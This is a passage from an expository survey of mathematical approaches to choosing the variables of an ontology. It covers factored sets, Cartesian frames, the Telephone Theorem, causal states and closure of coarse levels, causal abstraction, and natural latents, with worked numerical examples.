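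Garrabrant takes such an independence as evidence of orthogonality, meaning that the histories of the first bit and the XOR share no factors. The second bit and the XOR together determine the first bit, so every factor in the first bit's history is in the history of at least one of them. None is in the XOR's history, so all are in the second bit's. The same reasoning shows that the second bit's history contains all of the XOR's. Since the XOR varies, its history contains at least one factor, which is in the second bit's history but not the first's. The first bit is therefore strictly before the second.

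This conclusion holds for every factored set that fits the data, including those with hidden structure. Garrabrant allows a model to have more elements than there are observed worlds, with a map from each element to the world it looks like from outside. His second example uses this freedom for three bits, where the third depends on the first only through the second. A causal graph over the three bits can't orient this chain, because first → second → third implies the same independences as the reversed chain. The factored-set method puts all three bits in order when the XOR of the first two is included. A model with twelve elements shows that the example is consistent. Its factors are the first bit, the XOR, and a three-way choice that sets the third bit to 0, sets it to 1, or copies it from the second.

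Pearl's method would also order the original two bits if somebody added the XOR as a third node, since the second bit would then be a collider between the first bit and the XOR. The advantage of a factored set is that nobody has to think of the XOR in advance.

### Levels of description

The same feature lets one factored set include both detailed variables and a variable that summarises them, along with the relation between them. Let the two bits record whether each of two rooms is heated, and let the count be the number of heated rooms. The count can't be a factor because its parts contain one, two and one world, and all the parts of a factor have the same size, as Garrabrant mentions in his talk *Finite Factored Sets*. But the count is still a question, and its history consists of both rooms, so each room comes before it.

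Researchers have since extended factored sets to factored space models, which represent probabilistic and deterministic relationships together at every level of abstraction. The fundamental theorem also holds for these models, and it generalises the classical result about d-separation, the rule for reading independences off a Bayes net. The classical result assumes that the variables are already the nodes of a graph.

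Interventions on coarse variables are less straightforward. If neither room is heated, "make the count 1" could mean heating either room. Garrabrant calls a question counterfactable if its answer fixes every factor in its history, in which case we can change the answer and leave the remaining factors alone. The count isn't counterfactable, because a count of 1 doesn't fix which room is heated. He also offers a weaker condition, which requires only that the choice of room make no difference to anything we care about. This holds if we care only about the heating bill and both rooms cost the same to heat, but not if we care about the comfort of someone sitting in one of them.

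Researchers who work with graphs have also addressed the problem of determinism. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) strengthens the rule for reading independences off a graph so that it accounts for variables determined by others. In the ice-cream example, knowing the Celsius temperature then counts as knowing the Fahrenheit temperature. *Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2024) uses hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two nodes. It captures functional dependencies and gives a meaning to causal graphs with cycles. These proposals weaken one argument for giving up graphs, but someone must still supply the variables. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) comes closer to deriving variables, since it learns coarse ones from data, but it builds them from fine-grained variables that are already given.

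### Cartesian frames

A Cartesian frame also starts from a bare set of worlds, but it divides a situation into an agent and an environment. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define it as a set of options for the agent, a set of possible states of the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for every combination of the two. We can write it as a table with one row per option and one column per state. In one of their examples, an agent who wants a snack can ask for chocolate or not:

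| | Only oranges | Only apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

Suppose the agent enjoys each fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3, and we describe the worlds only by enjoyment. The first two columns become (2, 2) and the last two become (3, 2). Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical columns as the same state, so the four states of the environment shrink to two, "only fruit" and "chocolate too". This removes the distinction between apples and oranges, because it doesn't affect how much the agent enjoys the outcome. An agent that preferred apples would have to keep the distinction.

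The framework can also relate agents to one another. An agent that commits to fewer options is a subagent of its former self. A player is a subagent of the team, and the player's environment includes the other players. Garrabrant and colleagues compare frames through maps that carry one agent's options forward and the other's environment backward. They use these maps to show that every case of subagency combines both kinds, first restricting the agent's options and then splitting the agent.

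Cartesian frames have no probabilities, so they can't express independence, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding a probability measure to future work. Garrabrant also thinks that Cartesian frames mostly fail to capture time, and that factored sets keep many of their benefits. A factored-set model with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame in which neither factor is marked as the agent. The main limitation of Cartesian frames for studying ontologies is perhaps that we must specify the agent's options and the environment's states before the analysis begins.

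### Accidental independence

The fundamental theorem takes the structure as given and derives independences in the data from it. To infer structure from data, we have to assume that the independences we find come from orthogonality and are not accidents. The two coins from the first section violate this assumption. The match (whether the coins land the same way up) is independent of the first face and, by symmetry, of the second. If both independences were orthogonalities, the match's history would share no factor with the history of either face. But the two faces together determine the match, so its whole history lies within theirs. Its history would therefore be empty and the match would be constant, which it isn't. So no factored set can represent all the independences in the data as orthogonalities.

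We have to dismiss at least one of these independences as an accident. Keeping the independence of the match and the first face puts the first coin before the second, and keeping the other reverses the order. In the bag model both are accidents, because the match would have depended on each face if the friend had favoured one of the bags. So we can't use the method to choose between the bag and the match until someone finds a less symmetric set of coins.

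Garrabrant describes the simplest case of this, four equally likely worlds. Any two of the three questions (first bit, second bit, XOR) are then independent, but no factored set makes all three pairs orthogonal. He had hoped to infer a causal order among mathematical statements from an agent's degrees of belief in them, and he considers this case a major obstacle to doing so. Such beliefs would probably contain many sets of four equally likely possibilities.

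### Many factorisations, and grue again

The number of factorisations grows quickly with the number of worlds. Garrabrant counts 1,681 for eight worlds, 13,638,241 for twelve and more than 4 × 10²¹ for 24. He uses the independences in the data to rule out many models and draws only the conclusions on which all the remaining models agree, rather than trying to choose among the factorisations on formal grounds. In the noisy-line example, this was enough to order the bits.

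He hopes that the same reasoning can identify good concepts. Suppose a printed symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with colour independent of number. We could instead classify the symbol as "bleen" (a blue 0 or a green 1) or "grue" (a green 0 or a blue 1). Colour and number each have one factor in their history, whereas the grue–bleen question has both, so colour and number are more primitive and the new terms are derived. This is progress on Goodman's problem because the two vocabularies are symmetric as languages, but the frequencies can give us a reason to prefer one. If colour and the grue–bleen question had been independent instead, number would have been the derived concept.

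Goodman's emeralds are a harder case than the symbols, because there are no observed frequencies for emeralds first examined after time t. We can use factored sets to work out which of several varying properties are primitive, but not to assign probabilities to a combination that nobody has observed. An agent would need some other basis for those probabilities, such as a preference for simple hypotheses.

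### Noise, infinity and the cost of search

The argument about the noisy line requires exact independence, so small errors undermine it. If the line flips 11% of the 1s and 10% of the 0s, the mutual information between the first bit and the XOR is only about 0.0001 bits, but they are no longer independent, and the proof that the first bit came earlier no longer applies. Any real sample would show some discrepancy. An analyst can ignore dependence below some threshold, but the fundamental theorem covers only exact independence and gives no estimate of the error the threshold introduces.

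Garrabrant suggests that we might avoid relying on independences. If a model has three two-valued factors, its distributions have only three free numbers, while a distribution over six observed worlds has five. Data from such a model must therefore lie on a surface of at most three dimensions within the five-dimensional space of all distributions, and we could learn something about the factors from the surface's shape even if no two questions are independent. He offers this as a direction for research and gives no procedure. Noise would push the data off the surface too, but we could measure how far.

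The original theory also covers only finite sets, and it doesn't automatically extend to infinite ones. For an infinite series of coin tosses, the questions "Does every toss land heads?" and "Does every toss land tails?" both depend on every toss, so they shouldn't count as orthogonal. But if the tosses are independent, at least one of the two events has probability zero, and an event of probability zero is independent of every event. The two questions are therefore independent in every distribution that respects the factors, contrary to the fundamental theorem.

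Mathematicians have removed much of this restriction. In *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces* (2023), Matthias Mayer proved the theorem for any finite number of factors on measurable spaces, so factors can take a continuous range of values, as lengths and temperatures do. *Countably Factored Spaces* allows an infinite list of factors but proves only that orthogonality implies independence. Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2025) defines history for arbitrary families of random quantities and proves that histories characterise exactly which independences follow from assuming the family is independent. This answers the finiteness objection for the underlying theory, but it doesn't provide a way to infer the factors from data.

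That inference may take a lot of computation. A complete record of conditional independence has an entry for every triple of partitions, so two bits need 3,375 entries and three bits need about 71 billion. Garrabrant doesn't know whether any algorithm can always decide if a given temporal order follows from such a record. We can search ever larger models for a counterexample, but without a bound on their size, failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. We can also search for proofs like the one for the noisy line, but he says it is unclear whether this can be done efficiently. For now, people have to find the useful partitions themselves in all but tiny examples, which brings back some of the choice that the method was meant to remove.

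### Where the worlds come from

The set of worlds is also a choice. Garrabrant starts from worlds that are observably distinct, so the set depends on what an observer can distinguish. Someone who hears only how many of the two coins landed heads has three worlds instead of four, and because three is prime, the only factorisation is the trivial one. A larger model with hidden elements could still contain two separate coins, but the observer's data would give much less reason to prefer it. Starting from a set of worlds assumes less than starting from a list of variables, because we can say that two situations differ without saying how.

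Whether real situations break down into independent factors also remains open. *Finite Factored Sets LW transcript with running commentary* records a discussion in which one listener worried that the mathematics might fit reality poorly. In the same discussion, Ramana Kumar said that he was formalising the results in HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs. Such a check can establish that the theorems are correct, but judging how well they fit reality depends on applications, and the worked examples so far involve a few bits.

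Even a successful factorisation would probably be too fine-grained for an agent to think with. A room full of air has an enormous number of factors, and the agent needs a few summaries of them. Garrabrant suggests that a summary is good if, once we know it, we learn nothing more from the full details about whatever the agent cares about. If an agent cares only about its heating bill, and both rooms cost the same to heat, the number of heated rooms would meet this criterion. He calls the proposal vague and rough, and it depends on first listing what the agent cares about. For a system that changes over time, another standard is whether the summaries are enough to predict their own future values.

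## Finding coarse variables in the world's dynamics

In Wentworth's example of a gas, chaos soon leaves only a few useful summaries, such as temperature and pressure. Even if each collision only doubled the error in our estimate of where a molecule is going, an error of one part in a billion would overwhelm the estimate after about 30 collisions, which takes a molecule of air a few billionths of a second. But collisions don't change the total energy of the air in a sealed, insulated box, so a measurement of it will still be accurate a day later.

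We might therefore justify a unit of an ontology by which information the world's dynamics preserve or lose. There are several ways to make this idea precise, and they don't always select the same variables.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* uses the game of Telephone as a model of how information travels through the world. In the game, people in a line pass on a whispered message, which usually arrives garbled. Similarly, a toaster affects a distant thermometer only through the layers of air between them, with each layer passing on the effect to the next. Successive states of a gas form a similar line in time.

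Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on be the later links, where each link depends on the earlier ones only through the link just before it. The argument has four steps:

1. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) can't increase from one link to the next, because Mₙ₊₁ has no access to M₀ except through Mₙ.
2. Mutual information is never negative. If it is finite at the start, it must approach some limit as n grows.
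3. Close to that limit, each link loses almost nothing. The loss between Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ is I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁), so this quantity approaches zero.
4. If the loss is exactly zero, then P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) for every pair of values that can occur together. Write fₙ(Mₙ) for this conditional distribution. It contains everything that Mₙ reveals about the original message, and it is the same at both links: fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

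For example, suppose the first person whispers "yes" or "no" and claps once or twice, with all four combinations equally likely. Everyone repeats the claps exactly but gets the word wrong one time in ten.

| Times passed on | Bits left about the word | Bits left about the claps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 1 |

After twenty people, a listener's best guess about the original message depends almost entirely on the claps. Wentworth uses the term "deterministic constraints" for relations like the one between successive claps, and concludes that only these constraints carry information over long distances. For a box of gas, they include the conservation of energy, number of molecules and volume. These three quantities are equivalent to temperature, density and pressure, so the theorem gives a reason for describing a gas in the usual way. If someone discovered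 another conserved quantity, Wentworth would consider adding it to the list.

The constraints need to be exact only in the limit. Suppose we cut two pieces of string to match the length of a third, throw the third away, then replace each new piece with two copies in the same way, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. No string exactly matches its parent, but the average length in each generation gets closer to the average in the one before. Successive generations add errors to the average with variances of σ²/2, σ²/4, σ²/8 and so on, which add up to σ². Even after many generations, we can therefore estimate the original length from the average as well as if we had measured it once with an error of standard deviation σ. Wentworth suspects that all constraints that are exact only in the limit involve this kind of averaging, but he hasn't proved it.

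### Objections to the theorem

The theorem is part of a programme in which Wentworth tries to show that many different minds will settle on the same summaries, which he calls natural abstractions. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the programme in 2023. They formally proved the Telephone Theorem but argued that it establishes much less than readers tend to assume.

One gap is that the theorem doesn't guarantee a small summary. It constructs fₙ, the distribution of the original message given the current link, which we may not be able to describe with a few numbers. If every link passes on every detail, the theorem still holds, but the "summary" is as detailed as the original. An isolated gas that obeyed classical mechanics would be a chain of this kind, because its exact state at one moment fixes its state at every other moment. Wentworth explains the loss of detail by appealing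 to quantum uncertainty, which chaos quickly amplifies. He had also cited the theorem as evidence that distant parts of a system interact through a small summary. In his reply to the review, he accepted that this step came from intuitions about physics and arguably isn't true in general.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also object to the infinite limit. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but it makes no usable difference in another galaxy. Most useful concepts probably matter over a limited range, as the gear's speed does. The reviewers suggest looking for plateaus, stretches of the chain over which the information hardly falls. Wentworth agreed that the theory had to cover finite distances and later said that this had been harder than he expected.

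The results also depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles on a line have their midpoint at −2 or 2, and the first is 1 unit to the right or left of the second, with all four combinations equally likely. The two positions share 2 bits of information, since each determines the other, but the midpoint and the displacement share none. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, so a sensible variable shouldn't mix distant regions of space, and that redescribing each region separately makes no difference. Jenner doubted this, since a centre of mass is a reasonable variable even for many particles, and many small local redescriptions can add up to one that isn't local. Locality does seem to rule out many odd choices of variables, but no one has shown that it rules out enough.

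Another objection is that mutual information doesn't account for how much computation it takes to use the information. Some functions scramble a message easily but are practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message has lost no information, so it would count as perfectly conserved, even though no one could use it. Wentworth agreed entirely and said he was working mainly on how minds represent abstractions. The reviewers also worried that the programme had produced few experiments. Wentworth and a collaborator had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, and had basically failed. A more local version of the calculation worked quite well on a network that generates images, but he had published neither attempt.

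A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* points out that its summary runs in an awkward direction, because fₙ is a function of the distant link and we use it to infer the original message. An agent usually wants to summarise what is in front of it to predict something far away or in the future. We would need a separate argument to show which nearby details it can safely ignore.

### Causal states

Computational mechanics, a field that the physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues developed, starts from prediction. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities to every possible future:

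past x ~ past x′ if and only if P(future | x) = P(future | x′) for all futures of any length.

For example, suppose a lamp flashes red or green once a second, and red flashes always come in pairs. After a green flash or a completed pair, the lamp is equally likely to flash green or to start a new pair. The last colour alone isn't enough for prediction, since a red flash may be the first or the second of its pair. But all possible histories fall into two causal states, "halfway through a pair" and "not halfway through a pair". Neither state is a colour, so the method has produced a latent variable that wasn't in the data.

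Causal states are the coarsest grouping of pasts that loses no predictive information. They are unique, because any other grouping that predicts equally well splits some causal states into smaller groups. The current causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state. The states and their transition probabilities make up an ε-machine. A related idea, an observer's belief state, has guided experiments on transformers, the neural networks behind most language models.

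But the definition requires predicting everything in the data perfectly. If the data record every molecule in a gas, two pasts that differ in the position of one molecule will usually be in different causal states. To get coarser variables, we would need to decide which details to stop predicting. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) includes causal states as a special case of coarse-graining, but doesn't treat finding them as enough to show that a system has a higher level with its own regularities.

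### When a coarse level runs on its own

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) look for levels of description that don't need the details beneath them. Their guiding example is a computer program. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the computer's transistors.

Let X be the detailed process and Z a coarse-graining of it. We can compare two ways of predicting Z's future, one that uses only Z's past and another that uses the whole of X's past. The coarse level is informationally closed if the details provide no advantage:

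I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

We can also sort the pasts of Z, and separately the pasts of X, into causal states for predicting Z. The level is causally closed if the two sets of states match one to one. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent.

If X is a Markov chain, meaning that its next state depends only on its current one, there is a simple sufficient test. For any two states in the same group, the total probability of moving to each group must be the same. A chain that passes is strongly lumpable. Suppose a machine has four states, where 1 and 2 are two ways of running and 3 and 4 are two ways of being idle:

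| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | Total to {3, 4} | Total to {2, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If we merge 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the machine stops running with probability 0.1 whichever running state it is in, and starts again with probability 0.2 whichever idle state it is in. These two numbers define a valid two-state chain, so we can ignore the original four states if we only want to predict whether the machine will be running.

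Merging 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 fails. State 1 moves to {2, 4} with probability 0.35 and state 3 with probability 0.5, so the probability of moving from {1, 3} to {2, 4} depends on which state the process is in. In the long run, knowing the exact state gives about 0.05 bits more information about the next group than knowing only the current group. The merged process also has a memory that the original lacked. From {1, 3}, it moves to {2, 4} with probability 0.44 if it was in {2, 4} one step earlier and 0.40 if it wasn't.

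Only three of the fifteen partitions of the four states pass the test: the one that separates running from idle, the one that keeps all four states separate, and the one that merges them all. The grouping into {1, 3} and {2, 4} is rather like "grue", and the transition probabilities give us a reason to reject it.

A closed level can also save a lot of work. Rosas and colleagues describe a gas of n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, we choose a molecule at random and move it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, the number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend on z but not on which molecules are in the chamber, so the count is closed. For 40 molecules, tracking only the count reduces about a trillion detailed states to 41. The same approach works for the energy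 in a simplified version of the Ising model of a magnet, and for some simulations of refugees, where we can track the number of people in each camp without following every person.

A coarse process can be simple to describe without being closed. In another chain, states 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If the chain starts in a random state and we record only whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, the record looks like a series of fair coin tosses. Its past doesn't help predict the next group, even though the exact current state determines which group comes next. Rosas and colleagues say that this level has computational closure, a weaker condition under which the causal states of the coarse process are a coarse-graining of those of the detailed one. The coarse process meets this condition trivially because it has only one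 causal state.

### Symmetry as a source of closed levels

These tests can confirm that a level is closed but don't explain why closed levels exist. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, proposes that they come from symmetry. Suppose we can rearrange the parts of a system without changing any of its transition probabilities. If we group all the states that such rearrangements turn into one another, the groups form a closed level. In the two-chamber gas, swapping any two molecules leaves the dynamics unchanged, so each group contains all the states with a given count.

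A smaller set of symmetries gives a more detailed level. If 20 of the 40 molecules were heavy and moved less readily than the other 20, swapping a heavy molecule for a light one would change the dynamics. The total count would no longer be closed, but the pair of heavy and light counts would be, giving 441 coarse states instead of 41.

Rosas tested the idea on Hopfield networks, which store patterns and settle into one of them when started from a similar pattern. He trained networks of 20 × 20 neurons on the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Symmetry suggests several coarse variables, such as how closely the current pattern resembles each letter, however the letter is rotated or reflected. These variables predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size did.

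He also considers an observer who sees the system only through noisy measurements. If the measurements and the starting probabilities have the same symmetries as the dynamics, the observer can track the coarse state without forming beliefs about the detailed one. This may be the most useful result for the study of ontologies, because real agents never see every molecule.

Symmetry can't explain every case of closure, though. In the four-state machine, "running" is closed even though swapping the two running states would change the dynamics, since state 1 stays put with probability 0.6 and state 2 with probability 0.7. Rosas has a more general theorem that covers this case by requiring the symmetry to hold only after averaging over the rearrangements. But for any grouping, some set of rearrangements turns the states within each group into one another, so the general theorem seems close to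 a restatement of closure.

### Matching interventions

A variable can be good for prediction but useless for control. Suppose a person's risk of heart disease rises with "bad" cholesterol, L, and falls with "good" cholesterol, H, so that a risk score is L − 2H (the numbers here are invented). Suppose also that everyone's L is three times their H. The score is then always a quarter of total cholesterol, L + H. For example, someone with a total of 200 has L = 150, H = 50 and a score of 50. A doctor who knows the total therefore can't improve her prediction by measuring L and H separately.

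Now a drug raises someone's total from 200 to 240. If the drug acts only on L, the score rises to 90. If it acts only on H, the score drops to −30. The coarse model predicts 60 in both cases. The total was a perfect predictor until someone intervened, but "raise total cholesterol to 240" is ambiguous, just as "make the count 1" was for the heated rooms.

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's theory of causal abstraction excludes such variables. Each level has a causal model, which is a set of equations that determine its variables from one another and from background conditions. An intervention fixes some variables and overrides their equations. A map τ turns every detailed state into a coarse one. A detailed intervention corresponds to a coarse intervention if τ maps the detailed states that the first allows onto exactly the coarse states that the second allows. The coarse model is an abstraction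 of the detailed one if the following two procedures give the same answer for all background conditions and all permitted interventions:

- intervene in the detailed model, work out the result, and then apply τ;
- translate the intervention, carry it out in the coarse model, and work out the result there.

The cholesterol model fails because fixing L = 190 and H = 50 in the detailed model gives a score of 90, while fixing the total at 240 in the coarse model gives 60. It would pass if the only permitted interventions were diets that kept L at three times H. Beckers and Halpern also define a stricter, "constructive" kind of abstraction, in which each coarse variable summarises a separate cluster of detailed variables. These coarse variables are closer to what we would want as the units of an ontology, since we can tell which parts of the world each one is about.

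Closure sometimes provides the same guarantee. "Get the machine running" has a definite effect on whether it will be running at the next step, because states 1 and 2 are equally likely to lead to an idle state. "Put the machine in {1, 3}" has no definite effect on the next group. But Rosas and colleagues point out that causal closure supports claims about interventions only if the detailed process leaves out nothing relevant and its probabilities stay the same when someone intervenes. Otherwise it supports only predictions. In the cholesterol example, the probabilities came from a population in which L and H never varied independently.

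Someone must also supply the set of permitted interventions. For an agent, the natural choice would be the interventions it can perform. Rosas and colleagues observe that we can easily raise the average temperature of a glass of water but can hardly set the momentum of one molecule. The appropriate level would then depend partly on the agent's abilities, so two agents in the same world could reasonably have different ontologies.

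### Too many levels, or none

These criteria suit different situations. We can apply the Telephone Theorem when we know only that information passes through many stages, but it gives no guarantee at any particular stage. Testing for closure requires the detailed dynamics or enough data to estimate them. Testing for causal abstraction also requires knowing how the system would respond to interventions that may never have happened.

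All of them can accept too many variables. Rosas and colleagues consider someone who wanders around a network with several communities of closely connected nodes. The current node, the current community and the size of the current community can all form closed levels. This is reasonable, since they are useful for answering different questions, but closure gives no reason to prefer one. The same thing can also be counted twice, because if a system contains two exact copies of a process, each copy is a closed level.

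Some closed levels are trivial. A variable that never changes predicts itself perfectly, and pure noise also counts as closed because knowing the rest of the system doesn't help predict it. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by comparing the ε-machines of different levels instead of the levels themselves. A constant and a source of noise both have an ε-machine with a single state, so they count as equivalent and trivial, and two copies of a process count as one. This may also remove things that agents care about. Winning lottery numbers are pure noise, yet "the winning number" is a useful concept for anyone with a ticket. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the subject across several sciences, says it is also unclear how any kind of closure relates to novelty, another common way to define emergence.

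Other systems have no useful closed level. A chain with arbitrary transition probabilities almost never has one, because the test requires exact equalities. Merging states can even make a process harder to describe. Rosas and colleagues give a three-state chain with two causal states, and merging two of its states produces a process with infinitely many causal states. The longer the merged process stays in the combined state, the more likely it is to be in a particular one of the two original states, so a good prediction depends on exactly how long it has been there. In turbulent air, large eddies constantly exchange energy with smaller ones, so wherever we set the limit of detail, some of what we leave out will soon affect what we keep.

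Exact closure is probably too strict a requirement for most real systems. If state 1 of the machine led to an idle state with probability 0.11 instead of 0.10, the level would no longer be closed, but knowing the exact state would add only about 0.0001 bits to our prediction of the next group. It still seems reasonable to use "running" and "idle" in this case. But if we accept small errors, we have to choose a threshold, and several incompatible groupings may meet it.

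Finding the groupings is also difficult. There are 115,975 ways to partition ten states and about 52 trillion ways to partition twenty. Existing algorithms can find lumpable partitions without checking every possibility, and Rosas and colleagues show that these algorithms can be applied to causal states. But for large systems, the researchers regard estimating the causal states from data as the main practical obstacle.

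A variable can pass these tests and still be of little use as a concept. One example comes from a ring of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s in total, and 0 otherwise. Each old cell affects three new ones, so the parity of the ring (whether its total number of 1s is odd or even) never changes. For example, 10000 becomes 11001, which has three 1s instead of one. The parity carries information indefinitely, predicts itself perfectly and isn't trivial, since it depends on how the ring started. But if all patterns are equally likely, an observer who sees every cell except one knows nothing about the parity, so two observers who each missed a different cell couldn't use it to communicate. Temperature is more useful because two observers can each estimate it from a different part of a gas. This makes it a candidate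 for a natural latent, the kind of variable for which *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) guarantees a translation between agents.

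## Testing whether a concept will translate: natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee of translation applies to any kind of concept, not only physical ones like temperature. Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. Both models give the same probability to every combination of values, but they may explain those probabilities with different latent variables, as in Quine's problem of rival theories with the same predictions. Alice doesn't yet know which latent variable Bob uses, but she wants a guarantee that hers is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

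An agent can't guarantee that its concept will translate into another agent's concepts if the other agent may use any latent variable, since that variable could be unrelated to the observables. Wentworth and Lorell therefore assume that each agent's latent variable accounts for all the dependence between the observables.

### Mediation and redundancy

Write Λ for a latent variable. The theory uses two conditions:

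- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known. The error is the information they still share, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observable alone determines Λ. There are two errors, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the bits of Λ that each observable leaves undetermined.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. It is approximate if the errors are small but not zero.

In the game of Telephone from the last section, everyone repeats the claps exactly but sometimes gets the word wrong. Let X₁ be the original message and X₂ a later repetition. The number of claps is redundant because we can determine it from either message. After one repetition, the words share about half a bit of information, so the number of claps is a poor mediator. After twenty repetitions, the words share almost no information, so the number of claps is very nearly a natural latent.

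Either condition is trivial to satisfy alone. A constant is redundant, since anyone can work out its value without looking, and X₁ is a mediator, since once we know X₁ we can learn nothing more about it from the other observables. Satisfying both is difficult because the variable has to include everything that the observables share even partly, but can include only what they share completely.

### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

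The main theorem is that if M is a mediator and R is redundant, then M determines R. Suppose both conditions hold exactly. Then R equals both a function f₁(X₁) and a function f₂(X₂). Once we know M, the observables X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, so R has only one possible value once M is known. If R could still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, for example, independence would make f₁(X₁) = 0 and f₂(X₂) = 1 a quarter of the time, which is impossible because the two are always equal.

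*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) compares M to a pipe between the observables. Any information present at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so M also contains it.

With errors, the result becomes

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

We can prove this in two steps:

1. Once M is known, the remaining uncertainty about R has a part that X₁ would remove, I(R; X₁ | M), and a part that it wouldn't. The second part is at most H(R | X₁), since knowing M as well as X₁ can't make R less certain.
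2. The first part is at most I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₂). If X₂ determined R, then X₁ couldn't tell us more about R than it tells us about X₂. If X₂ leaves some of R undetermined, X₁ may reveal that too, but it can't reveal more than H(R | X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell reach essentially the same bound by manipulating Bayes nets. Their version counts the larger of the two redundancy errors twice.

### The translation theorem

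Alice's guarantee follows quickly. If her latent variable is natural, it is redundant. Bob's is a mediator by assumption, so his determines hers.

Conversely, under these assumptions, Alice's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it is a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ is a mediator, or he could use X₂. Alice's must therefore be a function of each of them separately, which is the redundancy condition.

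If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent determines the other's, so the two latents differ only in how their values are labelled. Otherwise, translation may work in only one direction. For two distant chunks of a gas, Alice might use the temperature while Bob uses the position and speed of every molecule in the first chunk. We can work out the temperature from Bob's variable, but we can't recover the position and speed of every molecule from the temperature.

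With approximate latents, the bound on H(Alice's | Bob's) combines Alice's redundancy errors, which she can measure, with Bob's mediation error, which she has to assume is small. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. As Wentworth and Lorell say, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

They also suggest that many minds will converge on natural latents without trying to communicate. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that predicts one observable from the other through a narrow channel would benefit from representing it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that must not depend on any single input would benefit from tracking it. These arguments are plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove that minds will converge, because it doesn't cover how a system learns.

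### A coin with an unknown bias

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are the observables.

The bias is an exact mediator because the batches are independent once we know it. The median of the first batch is roughly redundant because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves 0.058 bits undetermined on average. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of the possible biases lie that close to one half. For those coins, the median is about equally likely to take either value, which gives an estimate of 0.06 bits.

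Wentworth and Lorell's bound on the conditional entropy of the median given the bias is then 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately improves the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The actual conditional entropy is about 0.041 bits. If a variable has a conditional entropy of h bits, the best guess about it is wrong at most h/2 of the time, so even the looser bound guarantees that anyone who knows the bias can name the median correctly at least 94% of the time.

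### A noisy copy

Now let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The two bits share 0.531 bits of information. Here are four candidates for a natural latent, with their errors in bits:

| Latent variable | Left unmediated | Undetermined by the first bit | Undetermined by the second bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| The first bit | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
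| Whether both bits are 1 | 0.007 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| A hidden bit that each observed bit matches with probability 0.947 | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

None of the four does well, because the constant captures nothing the bits have in common and the other three include details that at least one bit can't supply. If Alice uses the first bit and Bob uses the second, knowing Bob's latent variable still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, which is the most the bound allows. Both agents can therefore have a good model of the data without having a concept that is sure to translate.

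### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists if and only if there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty and the observables X₁ and X₂ are independent given this shared value. A commenter on *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026) gives the example of two strings of random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are unrelated. The shared half is a natural latent.

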